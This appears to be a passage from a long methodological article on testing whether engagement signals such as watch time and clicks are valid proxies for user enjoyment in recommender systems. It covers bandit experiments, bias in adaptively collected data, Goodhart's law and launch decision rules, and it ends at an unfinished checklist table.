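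| Random assignment to a feed for weeks | People report enjoying a feed because it seems respectable | A free choice to keep or change the feed |
| Recognising a value-ranked feed | Very little, since each answer is right or wrong | A question about which feed they prefer |
| Dividing coins among posts | People give coins to sources with a good reputation | Coins that determine the posts they see next |

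Most of these additions give the answer consequences. People can say in a survey that they want fewer angry posts without changing their feed, but the answer matters if the app then removes those posts for a week. A researcher could have participants try an engagement-based feed and a feed built from their stated preferences for a few days each, then choose one for the following week. A random half would get the feed they chose, and the other half would get the alternative. At the end of the week, everyone would rate their satisfaction and choose again.

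If most people choose the engagement-based feed even when the choice is binding, their earlier survey answers probably reflected self-image. If they choose the feed based on their stated preferences, are more satisfied when they get it, and choose it again, then engagement was the misleading signal. The hardest result to interpret would be people choosing the stated-preference feed and later switching back, because they may have given in to temptation or found the feed boring. Their satisfaction during the week would help distinguish these explanations, since boredom should lower it before they switch and temptation might not.

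## Running a bandit algorithm on people under different rewards

The Twitter audit examined a ranking that the company had already built. Researchers can also study how an algorithm learns, by giving the same algorithm different reward signals and comparing what it chooses for people. If a signal is a good proxy for enjoyment, an algorithm that maximises it should please people about as much as one that maximises their own ratings.

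### One robot, three rewards

In *What you reward is what you learn*, Song, Okafuji and colleagues (2026) ran a bandit algorithm under different rewards on a talking robot in a Japanese shopping mall. The arms were six ways of speaking rather than kinds of recommended item, so the results can't show whether clicks or watch time are good proxies for enjoyment. They do show what happens when researchers try to change only the reward while an algorithm learns from the public.

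The robot, a 28-centimetre humanoid with a childlike appearance, stood next to the mall's floor maps and gave directions, though it could also chat. It spoke slowly, normally or fast, and a language model wrote its answers in either a concise or a detailed style. The algorithm received 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, under one of three definitions of success:

- Rating: the visitor rated their satisfaction at 6 or 7 out of 7 on a tablet.
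- Farewell: the conversation ended with thanks or a goodbye.
- Two turns: the robot and the visitor each spoke at least twice.

For each reward, the robot was to use every style five times and then choose styles by Thompson sampling for another 450 interactions, for a total of 480. Missing data reduced the two-turns run to 467. The whole deployment took 12 days.

Thompson sampling stores two numbers for each arm, α and β. They define a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each success rate between 0 and 1 is. Each success adds 1 to α, and each failure adds 1 to β. The estimated success rate is α / (α + β).

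In the farewell run, the normal-speed, concise style succeeded in four of its first five interactions. With the common starting values α = β = 1, this gives α = 5 and β = 2, for an estimated success rate of 5/7 ≈ 0.71. The estimate rises to 6/8 = 0.75 if the next visitor says goodbye and falls to 5/8 ≈ 0.63 if not.

The fast, detailed style failed all five times, which gives α = 1, β = 6 and an estimate of 0.14. For each new visitor, the algorithm draws a random value from each style's curve and picks the style with the highest value. With these numbers, the fast, detailed style would beat the normal, concise one in only about one draw in 130, and to be picked it would also have to beat the other four. The algorithm picked it three more times in the remaining 450 interactions, and it failed each time.

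The table gives each style's success rate and, in brackets, the share of interactions in which the robot used it.

| Style | Rating | Farewell | Two turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, concise | 40.9% (9.2%) | 33.3% (20.0%) | 59.6% (42.4%) |
| Slow, detailed | 48.7% (8.1%) | 0.0% (1.9%) | 25.0% (1.7%) |
| Normal, concise | 63.3% (20.4%) | 39.2% (30.8%) | 55.6% (21.2%) |
| Normal, detailed | 60.8% (50.0%) | 36.2% (21.9%) | 50.0% (3.9%) |
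| Fast, concise | 37.5% (3.3%) | 38.6% (23.8%) | 44.4% (5.8%) |
| Fast, detailed | 55.8% (9.0%) | 0.0% (1.7%) | 59.8% (25.1%) |

The robot's choice of style differed a lot between runs. When ratings were the reward, it used the normal, detailed style half the time. When the reward was two turns, it hardly ever used that style and used the slow, concise one most often. With farewells as the reward, it divided most of its time among four styles and rarely used the other two. Song and colleagues conclude that the definition of the reward fundamentally changes what the robot learns.

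### Other explanations for the differences

The conclusion is plausible, but the algorithm ran only once for each reward. The leading styles in each run were nearly tied, so early luck could have decided which one the algorithm favoured. In the rating run, the two normal-speed styles differ by 2.5 percentage points, with a standard error of about 6. A second run with the same reward might have settled on the concise style instead. Without repeated runs, nobody can tell how much of the difference between the results is due to the reward rather than chance.

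The researchers ran two conditions at a time, one on the second floor and one on the third, and started another whenever one finished. If visitors at different times or on different floors preferred different styles, that difference could look like an effect of the reward.

The researchers collected a baseline of 450 interactions in which the robot chose styles at random. They collected it mainly on holidays, while most of the data from the three learning runs came from weekdays, so they judged the comparison unfair and moved it to an appendix. The baseline is still useful because it gives success rates on all three rewards for the same set of interactions.

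| Style, chosen at random | Rating | Farewell | Two turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, concise | 41.9% | 27.0% | 40.5% |
| Slow, detailed | 40.3% | 29.2% | 51.4% |
| Normal, concise | 62.8% | 24.4% | 47.4% |
| Normal, detailed | 56.6% | 43.4% | 64.5% |
| Fast, concise | 73.7% | 50.0% | 67.1% |
| Fast, detailed | 71.6% | 47.3% | 75.7% |

The two fast styles did best on every reward. For these visitors, an algorithm with enough data would have learned to speak fast whichever of the three rewards it received. The ranking of the other styles depended on the reward, with the normal, concise style coming third for ratings and last for farewells.

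Circumstances also mattered. The slow, concise style led to two turns in 59.6% of 198 interactions in the learning run, but in only 40.5% of 74 in the random sample. This gap is nearly three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

The random sample also casts doubt on the paper's suggestion that long answers prevent a conversation from ending neatly. In that sample, 35 of 74 conversations in the fast, detailed style ended with a farewell, more than in any style except the fast, concise one. Song and colleagues offer the suggestion to explain the 0% farewell rates of the slow, detailed and fast, detailed styles, which they call "telling", but those rates come from nine and eight interactions respectively.

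For the farewell and two-turns rewards, three of the four authors watched each interaction on a video stream and pressed "Success" or "Failure", and the majority decided. Voting corrects one person's mistake but not an expectation all three share, such as expecting detailed answers to go on too long. It would be safer to have people outside the team judge transcripts with the robot's lines removed.

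The rating threshold creates a different problem. The researchers chose 6 because ratings in their earlier studies were high, and a cut-off of 5 would have counted most interactions as successes. A balanced split between successes and failures helps the algorithm tell the arms apart, but it doesn't show where satisfaction begins. Suppose ten visitors all give the slow style a 5, while five give the fast style a 6 and five give it a 2. The slow style has the higher average, 5 against 4, but it has no successes and the fast style has five. The algorithm would learn to choose the fast style, even though half the visitors rated it poorly. A researcher who wants to measure enjoyment should keep the whole scale, at least for the final comparison.

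### Why averages from a learning algorithm are too low

Even without these problems, the success rates from the three learning runs would tend to be too low. The algorithm stops choosing an arm that does badly at first by chance, so that arm's average stays low. An arm that does well at first by chance gets more rounds, which bring its average back down towards the true rate.

The following example shows the size of the error. Suppose a person has a 50% chance of liking any cooking or travel video. The algorithm shows one of each, then shows a third video of the kind the person liked, or a cooking video if the person liked both or neither. The four possible combinations of reactions to the first two videos are equally likely.

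| Liked at the start | Third video | Expected average, cooking | Expected average, travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Cooking | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Both | Cooking | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Cooking only | Cooking | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| Travel only | Travel | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| Mean of the four | | 0.4375 | 0.4375 |

In the first row, for instance, cooking has one failure and a third video with a 50% chance of success, so its expected average is (0 + 0.5)/2 = 0.25. Each kind has a true success rate of 50%, but its observed rate averages 43.75%.

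Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, derive the general formula for this case. With true success rates μ(c) for cooking and μ(t) for travel, the errors are

bias(cooking) = −½ × μ(c) × (1 − μ(c)) × μ(t)

bias(travel) = −½ × μ(t) × (1 − μ(t)) × (1 − μ(c))

At 0.5 each, both equal −0.0625, as in the table.

They also prove that, under two conditions, no arm's average reward is higher in expectation than its true mean, however many arms and rounds there are. First, a higher average never makes an arm less likely to be chosen, other things being equal. Second, when the algorithm doesn't choose an arm, that arm's past results don't affect which of the others it chooses. Epsilon-greedy and a version of UCB meet both conditions, and they extend the result to Thompson sampling. The bias disappears only if the number of times the algorithm chooses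 an arm doesn't depend on that arm's results.

More data don't necessarily correct averages that are too low. In simulations by Nie and colleagues with 500 rounds, the UCB algorithm's average for the best arm soon became accurate, because it kept choosing that arm. Its averages for the worse arms could stay too low. With an algorithm that always picked the arm with the highest average so far, even the best arm's average stayed too low, because in some runs that arm started badly and was never chosen again.

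This bias matters for tests of reward assumptions because a researcher may want to know how much people enjoyed each kind of item, not only which kind the algorithm chose most often. It can exaggerate the gap between a kind the algorithm showed often and one it showed rarely. It also affects the comics study, where four of the seven groups used a bandit, but it does not affect the comparison between that study's two fixed orders.

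### Weighting by the probability of selection

The best-known correction needs one extra number in the log, which is the probability with which the algorithm chose each arm in each round. The researcher divides every reward by the probability that its arm had of being chosen:

estimate for arm a = (1/T) × Σₜ [rₜ / pₜ(a) if the algorithm chose a, otherwise 0]

Here T is the number of rounds, rₜ is the reward in round t, and pₜ(a) is arm a's probability in that round, given everything that happened before. An arm with a probability of 0.2 appears in one such round in five, so its reward is multiplied by five. This weight cancels out the chance of appearing, so the expected value of every round is the arm's true mean. This method is called inverse-probability weighting.

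Weighting requires that every arm always has some chance of being shown. In the video example, cooking had no chance of a third video after losing the first comparison, and weighting can't recover a result that never occurs. Suppose instead that the algorithm shows the leading kind with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2. The next table gives cooking's expected average under three methods. The weighted estimate uses rounds 1 and 3 because cooking had no chance in round 2.

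| Liked at the start | Always show the leader | With exploration | With exploration and weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Both | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Cooking only | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Travel only | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Mean of the four | 0.4375 | 0.4625 | 0.5000 |

Exploration alone removes part of the bias, and the weights remove the rest.

Thompson sampling doesn't calculate these probabilities, but the researcher can find them by repeating a round's random draws several thousand times and counting how often each arm wins. Song and colleagues logged the Beta parameters at every interaction, so they could still do this for the mall data. But the weights would be unstable. If a style has a 1% chance of selection, a single success counts as 100, and the estimate depends heavily on whether that success occurred.

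A minimum exploration rate prevents this. With six arms, the software could choose at random in 30% of rounds and use Thompson sampling in the rest. Each arm's probability would then be 0.05 plus 0.7 times its Thompson probability, so always between 5% and 75%. In the mall, every style would have had about 22 or more of the 450 later interactions, whereas the fast, detailed style had only three in the farewell run. More people would get a style the algorithm already rates as poor, which is easier to accept in a paid study than in a live product.

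Weighting also helps when the mix of participants changes during the study. If the algorithm happens to favour one style on a busy Saturday, an ordinary average confuses the effect of the style with the effect of the day, while the weighted one estimates the style's average reward over all rounds. Weighting doesn't remove satiation, such as when a person has just watched ten cooking videos. The weighted estimate still describes how much people like cooking videos after the sequences this algorithm produced, and another algorithm might produce different sequences.

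### Keeping a separate random group

A simpler remedy is to assign some people to a group in which the software picks arms at random, regardless of feedback. Ordinary averages from this group are unbiased because results don't affect selection.

The comparison group has to run at the same time as the others. *Challenges and Solutions for Bandits in the Wild* did this well, assigning 356 people to its quiz recommender and 357 to random questions when they registered. The comparison of participation could therefore include everyone assigned. Participation was almost the same, with 53.1% of the recommender group and 54.9% of the random group starting at least one question. The later comparison of correct answers did not have this advantage because the analysis dropped most participants.

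A random group can also show how much people would enjoy the choices that another algorithm learned. The researcher multiplies each arm's average in the random group by how often the algorithm chose that arm, then adds the results. Applied to the mall study, using its published counts, this gives the share of visitors in the random sample's crowd who would have given a high rating:

| How the robot chose its style | Expected share of high ratings |
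|---|---|
| Learning from ratings | 57.1% |
| Learning from farewells | 59.6% |
| Learning from two turns | 56.2% |
| At random | 58.0% |

The first three figures have standard errors of about 3 percentage points, so they show no sign that any reward led to more satisfied visitors than another, or than choosing at random. These figures don't appear in the paper, and they describe a mostly holiday crowd. Weekday visitors may have liked the normal-speed styles more, in which case the robot that learned from ratings would look better. Still, the figures show why comparing what algorithms choose isn't enough. Two algorithms can make very different choices that please people equally, and the results reported for each learning run in the mall measure success only on the reward that run used.

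### A version that could test a reward signal

For a video app, a researcher could randomly assign each participant to one of four groups:

1. A bandit that learns from the share of each video watched
2. A bandit that learns from whether the person finishes the video
3. A bandit that learns from the person's enjoyment ratings
4. Videos chosen at random

All four groups would run during the same hours with the same videos and algorithm settings. Participants would be free to skip videos. Everyone would rate their enjoyment in the same way, even in the groups where the algorithm never receives the ratings. The main outcome would be each person's average enjoyment, so the groups would be compared on the same measure regardless of which reward each one used.

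Two comparison groups, one whose bandit learns from ratings and one that gets random videos, make the result interpretable. Suppose that people whose bandit learned from watch time enjoy their videos no more than people who get random ones. If the bandit that learned from ratings does much better than random, watch time is a poor signal. If it also does no better than random, the result doesn't show whether watch time is a poor signal, because the algorithm may have had too little time to learn, or people may like all the kinds of video equally. This could easily happen, since none of the four bandits in the comics study clearly beat a fixed rotation, even though all four learned from enjoyment scores.

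Rating groups have an unfair advantage because their algorithm learns how each person uses the scale as well as what that person enjoys. As a check, experimenters could ask all participants at the end whether they would like another session with the same algorithm and no extra pay.

The researcher must also decide which participants' feedback to pool. If each participant has a separate bandit, the participants are independent, so the usual power calculation applies, but fifty videos may be too few for the bandit to learn much. A single bandit shared by a whole group learns more, but the group then provides only one independent run, as in the mall. The researcher could instead divide each group into teams, for example ten, give each team its own bandit, and treat the team as the unit of randomisation.

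Alternatively, the study could have two phases. In the first, the bandits learn from one set of people. The researcher then freezes what they have learned and tests it on new participants, assigned at random. Ordinary averages are valid in the second phase because nothing the new participants do affects what anyone sees. The result applies only to those frozen algorithms, because another learning phase with the same reward could have produced different ones.

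### Two experiments with job seekers

Two large field experiments used fixed rankings instead of bandit algorithms. In *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get*, Bied, Caillou and colleagues (2026) worked with France's public employment service to compare ways of recommending vacancies. They trained most of the rankings on past data, each with its own objective, and then randomly assigned job seekers to them.

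The service emailed 102,314 people in March 2022, of whom 18,947 took part, and 150,000 in June 2023, of whom 30,973 took part. Each participant saw up to ten vacancies and rated the first two from 0 to 10. The researchers also recorded clicks, applications and hires for every vacancy shown.

The first experiment compared two existing rankings. One ranked vacancies by how well they fitted the criteria people had given when they registered, such as occupation, skills, distance and minimum wage. The other used a neural network trained to predict who would be hired. Three mixtures of the two kept the top quarter, half or three-quarters of vacancies by hiring prediction, then ranked those by the stated criteria.

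People rated vacancies from the stated-criteria ranking lowest. The hiring ranking scored 0.15 points higher, and the mixture that kept the top half scored 0.24 points higher. The mixture also had the highest click rate, 0.64 percentage points above the stated-criteria ranking. Bied and colleagues take this as evidence that job seekers care about both the job and their chance of getting it. But the mixture's lead over the hiring ranking was less than two standard errors, so the evidence that it beats both rankings is weak.

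For the second experiment, the researchers added a ranking based on predicted applications and an improved hiring ranking that used predicted applications and the stated criteria. The table shows how much higher each ranking scored than the stated-criteria ranking, which had an average rating of 4.94. Clicks and applications are in percentage points of the vacancies shown.

| What the ranking optimised | Rating | Clicks | Applications |
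|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted hiring (neural network) | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.09 |
| Predicted hiring (gradient-boosted trees) | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Improved hiring prediction, mixed with stated criteria | 0.58 | 1.14 | 0.22 |
| Improved hiring prediction | 0.64 | 1.17 | 0.29 |
| Predicted applications | 0.80 | 1.28 | 0.38 |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the 0.09 for applications. The hiring rankings in the first two rows had the same objective but differ by 0.10 points in rating. The choice of software therefore matters too, and a fair comparison of objectives should use the same software for each.

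Behaviour matched ratings here, unlike for political posts on Twitter. The ranking trained on applications received both the most applications and the highest ratings, while the one built from people's stated criteria came last on every measure. Behaviour and ratings may have matched because applying for a job takes effort and thought, whereas people may reply to a tweet in anger within seconds. People gave their criteria on a form, and they may not have known exactly what would appeal to them until they saw it.

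However, people rated short descriptions of vacancies, not jobs they had worked in. The experiments support using applications as a signal of which vacancies look attractive, but they don't show whether applications lead people to jobs they enjoy.

Bied and colleagues argue that even a perfect prediction of applications would be the wrong objective, because an application shows only that a vacancy seemed worth the trouble. It doesn't show by how much, or whether the person has a realistic chance. In their model, the value of showing a vacancy is proportional to

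p × [−ln(1 − a)]

where a is the probability that the person applies and p is the probability of being hired after applying. Suppose one vacancy has a = 0.10 and p = 0.02, and another has a = 0.05 and p = 0.06. A ranking based on applications puts the first on top. But their values are about 0.0021 and 0.0031, so the second is worth almost half as much again.

By this measure, the improved hiring ranking did best, with the application ranking a little behind. Which ranking comes first depends on whether the outcome is people's ratings or the model's estimate of their welfare. The estimate relies on assumptions that the experiments couldn't fully check, such as that job seekers know their chances of being hired. Actual hires might have shown which ranking was better, but the first experiment recorded only three from its recommendations. In the second, no ranking differed from the stated-criteria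 one at the 5% level, and Bied and colleagues say that detecting such differences would take samples several orders of magnitude larger.

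## Deciding what the result permits before launch

Researchers often summarise a test of signal validity as a correlation between the reward signal and enjoyment. A team deciding whether to launch needs to know how much enjoyment people lose when the algorithm picks items by the signal instead of by enjoyment. The correlation alone isn't enough to determine this loss, because it describes all the items in the study, while an algorithm shows people only the items it ranks highest.

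### How much enjoyment a signal costs

The standard case assumes that, across the items one person might see, the signal and enjoyment both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and have correlation ρ. If both are measured in SD from their averages, an item with signal s has an average enjoyment of ρ × s. When the algorithm picks the item with the highest signal out of N, the expected results are

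enjoyment of the pick = ρ × m(N)

enjoyment lost = (1 − ρ) × m(N)

where m(N) is the average value of the highest of N random draws from a standard normal distribution. The table uses ρ = 0.6.

| Items to choose from | Picked by the signal | Picked by enjoyment | Enjoyment lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.92 | 1.54 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 1.50 | 2.51 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 1.94 | 3.24 | 1.30 |
| 10,000 | 2.31 | 3.85 | 1.54 |

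If a person's enjoyment scores average 5 with an SD of 1 point, the item that the signal ranks highest out of 100 scores about 6.5, while the item she would enjoy most scores about 7.5. A larger catalogue widens this gap, but she also enjoys the signal's pick more. As long as the bell-curve assumption holds, even a weak signal is worth following when a team has nothing better.

In this formula, ρ should be the correlation within each person, corrected for random error in the ratings but not in the signal, because the algorithm has to use the signal with its error. In the earlier example, with an observed correlation of 0.59 and a rating reliability of 0.6, this gives 0.59 / √0.6 ≈ 0.76.

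### When the algorithm reaches items unlike those tested

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being good when people make it a target. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes several ways this can happen. In the "regressional" kind, the measure is merely imperfect, as in the table above. In the "extremal" kind, optimisation pushes beyond the range where the measure correlated with the goal, and items there may behave very differently.

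In a hypothetical app, 1% of videos promise a surprising ending that never comes. People watch them to the end, so the signal is 6 SD above average, but enjoyment is 1 SD below average. The other 99% follow the bell curves with ρ = 0.6.

| Items to choose from | Chance that they include such a video | Average enjoyment of the pick |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.74 |
| 100 | 63% | −0.08 |
| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | −1.00 |

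The video picked from 100 is slightly worse than a random one, even though the correlation across the whole catalogue is still 0.46. The formula for bell curves would predict a gain of 1.15 SD from that choice. A study that used forty random videos would have a 67% chance of including none of the misleading ones.

Mathematical work on Goodhart's law finds the same contrast. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that a measure's correlation with the goal fades very slowly under optimisation if the measure's errors follow a bell curve, but can turn negative if very large errors are common enough. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) distinguishes a weak form, where further optimisation becomes useless, from a strong form, where it does harm. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) finds that the damage also depends on how the errors relate to the goal.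 If people enjoyed the misleading videos as much as average ones, choosing among 1,000 would neither help nor hurt them. Researchers can only find this out by asking people about the items with extreme signals.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, work out how far an algorithm can safely move from what it showed before. They start from a signal that has correlation r with the true goal under the old behaviour. For a feed, their guarantee amounts to

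enjoyment gain ≥ (signal gain − √(1 − r²) × √χ²) / r

with both gains in SD. The quantity χ² measures how much the mix of items has changed. For each kind of item, the researcher squares the change in its share of the feed, divides by its old share, and adds up the results.

If four kinds of video each made up 25% of the old feed and make up 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the new one, χ² is 0.2. With r = 0.6, a signal gain of 0.4 SD then guarantees an enjoyment gain of at least 0.07 SD, but a signal gain of 0.3 SD doesn't guarantee any. If the new feed includes a kind of item that the old feed never showed, χ² is infinite because the old share is zero, and no signal gain guarantees an enjoyment gain.

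Laidlaw and colleagues recommend penalising the algorithm for moving away from its old behaviour. A better signal allows a smaller penalty, but only somewhat smaller. In the version that *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on, the penalty is proportional to √(1 − r²), so raising r from 0.6 to 0.9 only about halves it. Laidlaw and colleagues ran experiments on simulated traffic, epidemics and blood glucose, and on language model training, but not on a recommender.

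A team can reduce the problem by running the unreleased algorithm on the full launch catalogue and asking participants to rate its top picks, mixed with items from the current feed. This measures how much participants enjoy the kinds of items the algorithm would recommend after launch.

### Five decisions and the results that support them

Before collecting data, the team should choose the largest loss of enjoyment it would accept. The loss is how much less people enjoy the new items ranked highest by the signal than those ranked highest using their own earlier ratings. The table uses a margin of 0.3 points on a scale from 1 to 9.

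| Decision | Result that supports it |
|---|---|
| Keep the signal | The loss is below 0.3, and people enjoy the picks at least as much as the current feed |
| Correct the signal | The loss is above 0.3 but falls below it after an adjustment for something the company records, such as video length |
| Combine it with survey answers | No such adjustment is enough, but a ranking that also uses survey answers brings the loss below 0.3 |
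| Change the model of the user | Enjoyment of the same items differs by more than 0.3 depending on their order or on what came before |
| Delay the launch | People enjoy the picks less than the current feed by more than 0.3, or the data can't rule this out |

The whole confidence interval has to fall on one side of the margin to support a decision, as in an equivalence test. An interval for the loss from 0.05 to 0.22 supports keeping the signal, and one from 0.45 to 0.75 supports correcting it or adding surveys. An interval from 0.10 to 0.60 supports neither, so the team needs more participants. The team should test any correction on new participants, because a correction chosen to fit one group's ratings will look better in that group than it is.

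Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, describe how Spotify writes rules that state the decision for every possible combination of results. Success metrics should improve, guardrail metrics mustn't worsen by more than a set margin, and a significant worsening in any deterioration metric raises an alarm. Quality metrics check the experiment itself, for instance whether the groups have the intended sizes.

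A video team might use enjoyment as its success metric, with three guardrails for enjoyment among light users, enjoyment among heavy users, and willingness to return. Schultzberg and colleagues show that guardrails don't need stricter significance levels, since the product has to pass all of them. But each guardrail adds another chance of rejecting a good product. If the four tests are independent and have 80% power each, a good product will pass all of them only 41% of the time. Giving each test 95% power guarantees at least 80% power overall, but requires about 75% more participants for one-sided tests at the 5% level.

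### What may not carry over to the platform

Paid participants give each item extra attention, so the test may score a demanding documentary too high and an easy clip that suits someone half-watching on a bus too low.

Novelty can make a change look better than it is. *Pareto optimal proxy metrics* (2023) lists novelty effects, user learning and system learning among the reasons why short-term and long-term results differ. If a new feed adds a lasting 0.1 points of enjoyment, and curiosity adds another 0.4 that halves every week, the first session will show a gain of 0.5 points, but four weeks later the gain will be 0.125. Inviting participants back after a few weeks costs more, but it can reveal such a decline.

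A study can also give the wrong weight to different users. Suppose light users gain 0.2 points from a new ranking and heavy users lose 0.4. In a study with 80% light users, the average gain is 0.08. But if heavy users account for 80% of the sessions on the platform, the average session gets worse by 0.28. The team should decide beforehand whether it cares about the average person or the average session, and weight the results to match actual use.

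No study with a fixed set of items can show how creators will respond. Once creators learn which videos the algorithm favours, they have a reason to make more of them. In the earlier example, raising the share of videos with misleading endings from 1% to 5% cuts average enjoyment of the top-ranked video of ten from 0.74 SD to 0.15 SD, although neither the algorithm nor the users have changed. A team could ask a few creators to make videos that score as highly as possible on the signal, then have participants rate them.

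### The seven-week experiment on X

A feed's effects can also last after the feed is gone. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Nature), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) studied active US users of X in the summer of 2023. At the start, 76% used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. They randomly assigned each user to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The final survey had 4,965 participants.

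This design contains two experiments. One tests the effect of switching the algorithm on for people who had been using the chronological feed, and the other tests the effect of switching it off for the rest.

| Outcome, in SD | Switching on | Switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0.14 (p = 0.014) | −0.06 (p = 0.081) |
| Conservative views on policy and news | 0.12 (p = 0.004) | 0.02 (p = 0.453) |
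| Following conservative activists | 0.18 (p = 0.010) | −0.01 (p = 0.790) |
| Low wellbeing | 0.03 (p = 0.344) | 0.01 (p = 0.632) |

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed users posts by conservative activists, and some users followed those accounts and kept following them. After the experiment, the chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Someone who switches the algorithm off after using it for years still follows the accounts it helped her find.

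A significant effect in one group and a non-significant one in the other don't prove that the effects differ. If switching off undid switching on, the two numbers in each row would have the same size and opposite signs. For political views, the published figures are about 2.9 standard errors from this pattern, so the asymmetry is fairly convincing. For engagement, they are only about 1.3 standard errors from it, so the two effects could well be equal and opposite.

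The explanation for the asymmetry is less certain than the asymmetry itself. People on the chronological feed had actively chosen it, and Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that they may react differently for reasons the survey didn't measure. Compliance was also imperfect, with 85% of participants saying they had used their assigned feed most or all of the time. Participants reported their life satisfaction but not whether they enjoyed the posts, so the experiment doesn't test signal validity.

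The experiment does show how a feed can change the conditions under which people later judge it. Participants in a half-hour session have little chance to build up a new list of accounts and get used to it. The experiment also complicates the Twitter audit, because the chronological timelines there came from accounts that people may have found through the algorithm. A team could study lasting effects by randomly assigning new users to a ranked or an unranked feed for several weeks, then giving everyone the unranked feed and checking whether one group enjoys it more.

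### Confirming the result with real users

After a successful study, the team can release the algorithm to a small random share of users and ask them the same enjoyment question it asked the study participants. A control group should get the question at the same rate and at the same points in a session.

Engagement and enjoyment may point in different directions in such a test. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, analyses a similar problem at Netflix, where engagement responds quickly to changes but the company ultimately cares about whether members stay. He combines the estimated effects on both outcomes into one score:

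blended effect = a × effect on the proxy + (1 − a) × effect on the main outcome

The best weight a is larger when the proxy is good and smaller when the experiment is large. With the figures from Chou's simulation, the proxy determines nearly all of the blended score at 1,000 people per group, while the proxy and the main outcome contribute about equally at 20,000.

Estimating the weight requires many past experiments, which a new product lacks. Even large companies may struggle to measure the outcome they care about. *The Noise Is the Signal* (2026) examined 262 experiments on one consumer platform, with a median of 2.25 million customers per group. Short-term profit, the main outcome, was the least reliably measured of 70 metrics. A small live test that finds no change in enjoyment is therefore weak evidence against the original study.

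When the team extends the release, it can keep a random few per cent of users on the old version for several months to keep measuring the effect. In *Billion-Scale Thumbnail Optimization for Uncurated Short-Form Videos via Multi-Armed Bandits*, Han, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) describe a bandit at Google that chose preview images for short videos, at first for a small share of users, such as 5%. A comparison with a group held back from the change showed that the bandit's benefit grew over the weeks, then jumped after the full release. They attribute this to traffic, because a bandit learns faster when it receives more responses.

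The final gains included a 3.23% rise in "satisfied engagement", but that metric is built from watch time and actions such as likes and saves. The bandit was also rewarded for visits or sustained playback, so the gains are unsurprising. If the reward were misleading, more traffic would help a bandit find misleading images faster, and any harm might become visible only after the full release.

If creators start making worse videos, the held-back group will see them too, and the difference between the groups may stay the same while everyone enjoys the app less. The team should also track the level of enjoyment over time. Every month or so, it can recalculate the relation between signal and enjoyment, using the items the algorithm now ranks highest and a random sample of others. If there is a loss above the original margin, the team should carry out the response it agreed on before launch.

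### Training a recommender on questionnaire answers

Some companies go further and train their algorithms on what people say. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the Chinese video company Kuaishou. Viewers see the question "Are you satisfied with this video?" in a small box under a video and can tap "satisfied", "dissatisfied" or "uncertain".

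The questionnaire appears on about 0.5% of video views, and fewer than 2% of people who see it respond, so there is at most one answer per 10,000 views. For a live test to detect a rise in satisfaction from 70% to 71% with 80% power, each group would need about 33,000 answers, or at least 330 million views.

In ordinary training, the huge volume of clicks and watch time would swamp these answers. Li and colleagues give the questionnaire its own path through the model:

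1. A small set of extra parameters learns from the answers alone. The main model uses their output, but behavioural data can't change them.
2. A separate network learns to rank videos with satisfied answers above those with dissatisfied ones.
3. The main model gets an additional training objective, based on pairs of better and worse answers. It pushes the model to favour the better video in each pair, using the separate network as a reference point.

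Only the main model ranks videos for users. In a seven-day live test on 5.1% of traffic, the system did better than the existing one in both parts of the platform where the team tried it.

| Change compared with the existing system | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied answers | +0.929% | +0.531% |
| Dissatisfied answers | −0.652% | −1.129% |
| Watch time | +0.563% | +0.456% |
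| Seven-day retention measure | +0.042% | +0.043% |

The paper calls the gains in the main metrics statistically significant but gives no confidence intervals for the table.

The system handles a shortage of answers better than bias in who gives them. The question appears only after someone has watched at least seven seconds or half of the video, so people who leave at once are never asked. The training objectives, as published, also don't adjust for who chooses to answer. In the live test, a questionnaire response measure rose by about 1.6% in both settings, so the new system may have changed who answered as well as how satisfied people were. Li and colleagues check the questionnaire by showing that satisfied viewers also engage more, which is reassuring but can't show that the answers are right when they disagree with behaviour.

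Two systems at Meta address selection more directly. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues asked people how likely they were to return for more posts like the one they had just seen. The question appeared at random, even after videos that people had skipped. They then gave more weight to answers from the kinds of users who rarely respond. If 10% of keen users and 1% of casual users answer, each casual user's answer should count ten times as much. If the two groups are the same size, and 90% of keen users and 60% of casual users are satisfied, the raw answers put overall satisfaction at 87%, while the weighted answers give the correct figure of 75%. As in the MovieLens study, weighting corrects only for differences that the researchers have recorded.

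In a 14-day test, sessions per user rose by 0.030% (margin of error 0.026) and "not interested" feedback fell by 2.6% (margin 1.3). Bakhshi and colleagues accept that these results do not measure long-term value.

The other system, described in Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026), estimates how well a video matches the viewer's interests. When Meta's earlier rules classed a video as a match, viewers agreed 48.3% of the time. A model trained on weighted survey answers raised agreement to 63.2%. In a test on over 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4% and low ratings fell by 6.84%. These are Meta's own figures, reported without uncertainty intervals, and they measure interest rather than enjoyment.

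### A checklist for judging someone else's study

| Question | Warning sign |
|---|---|
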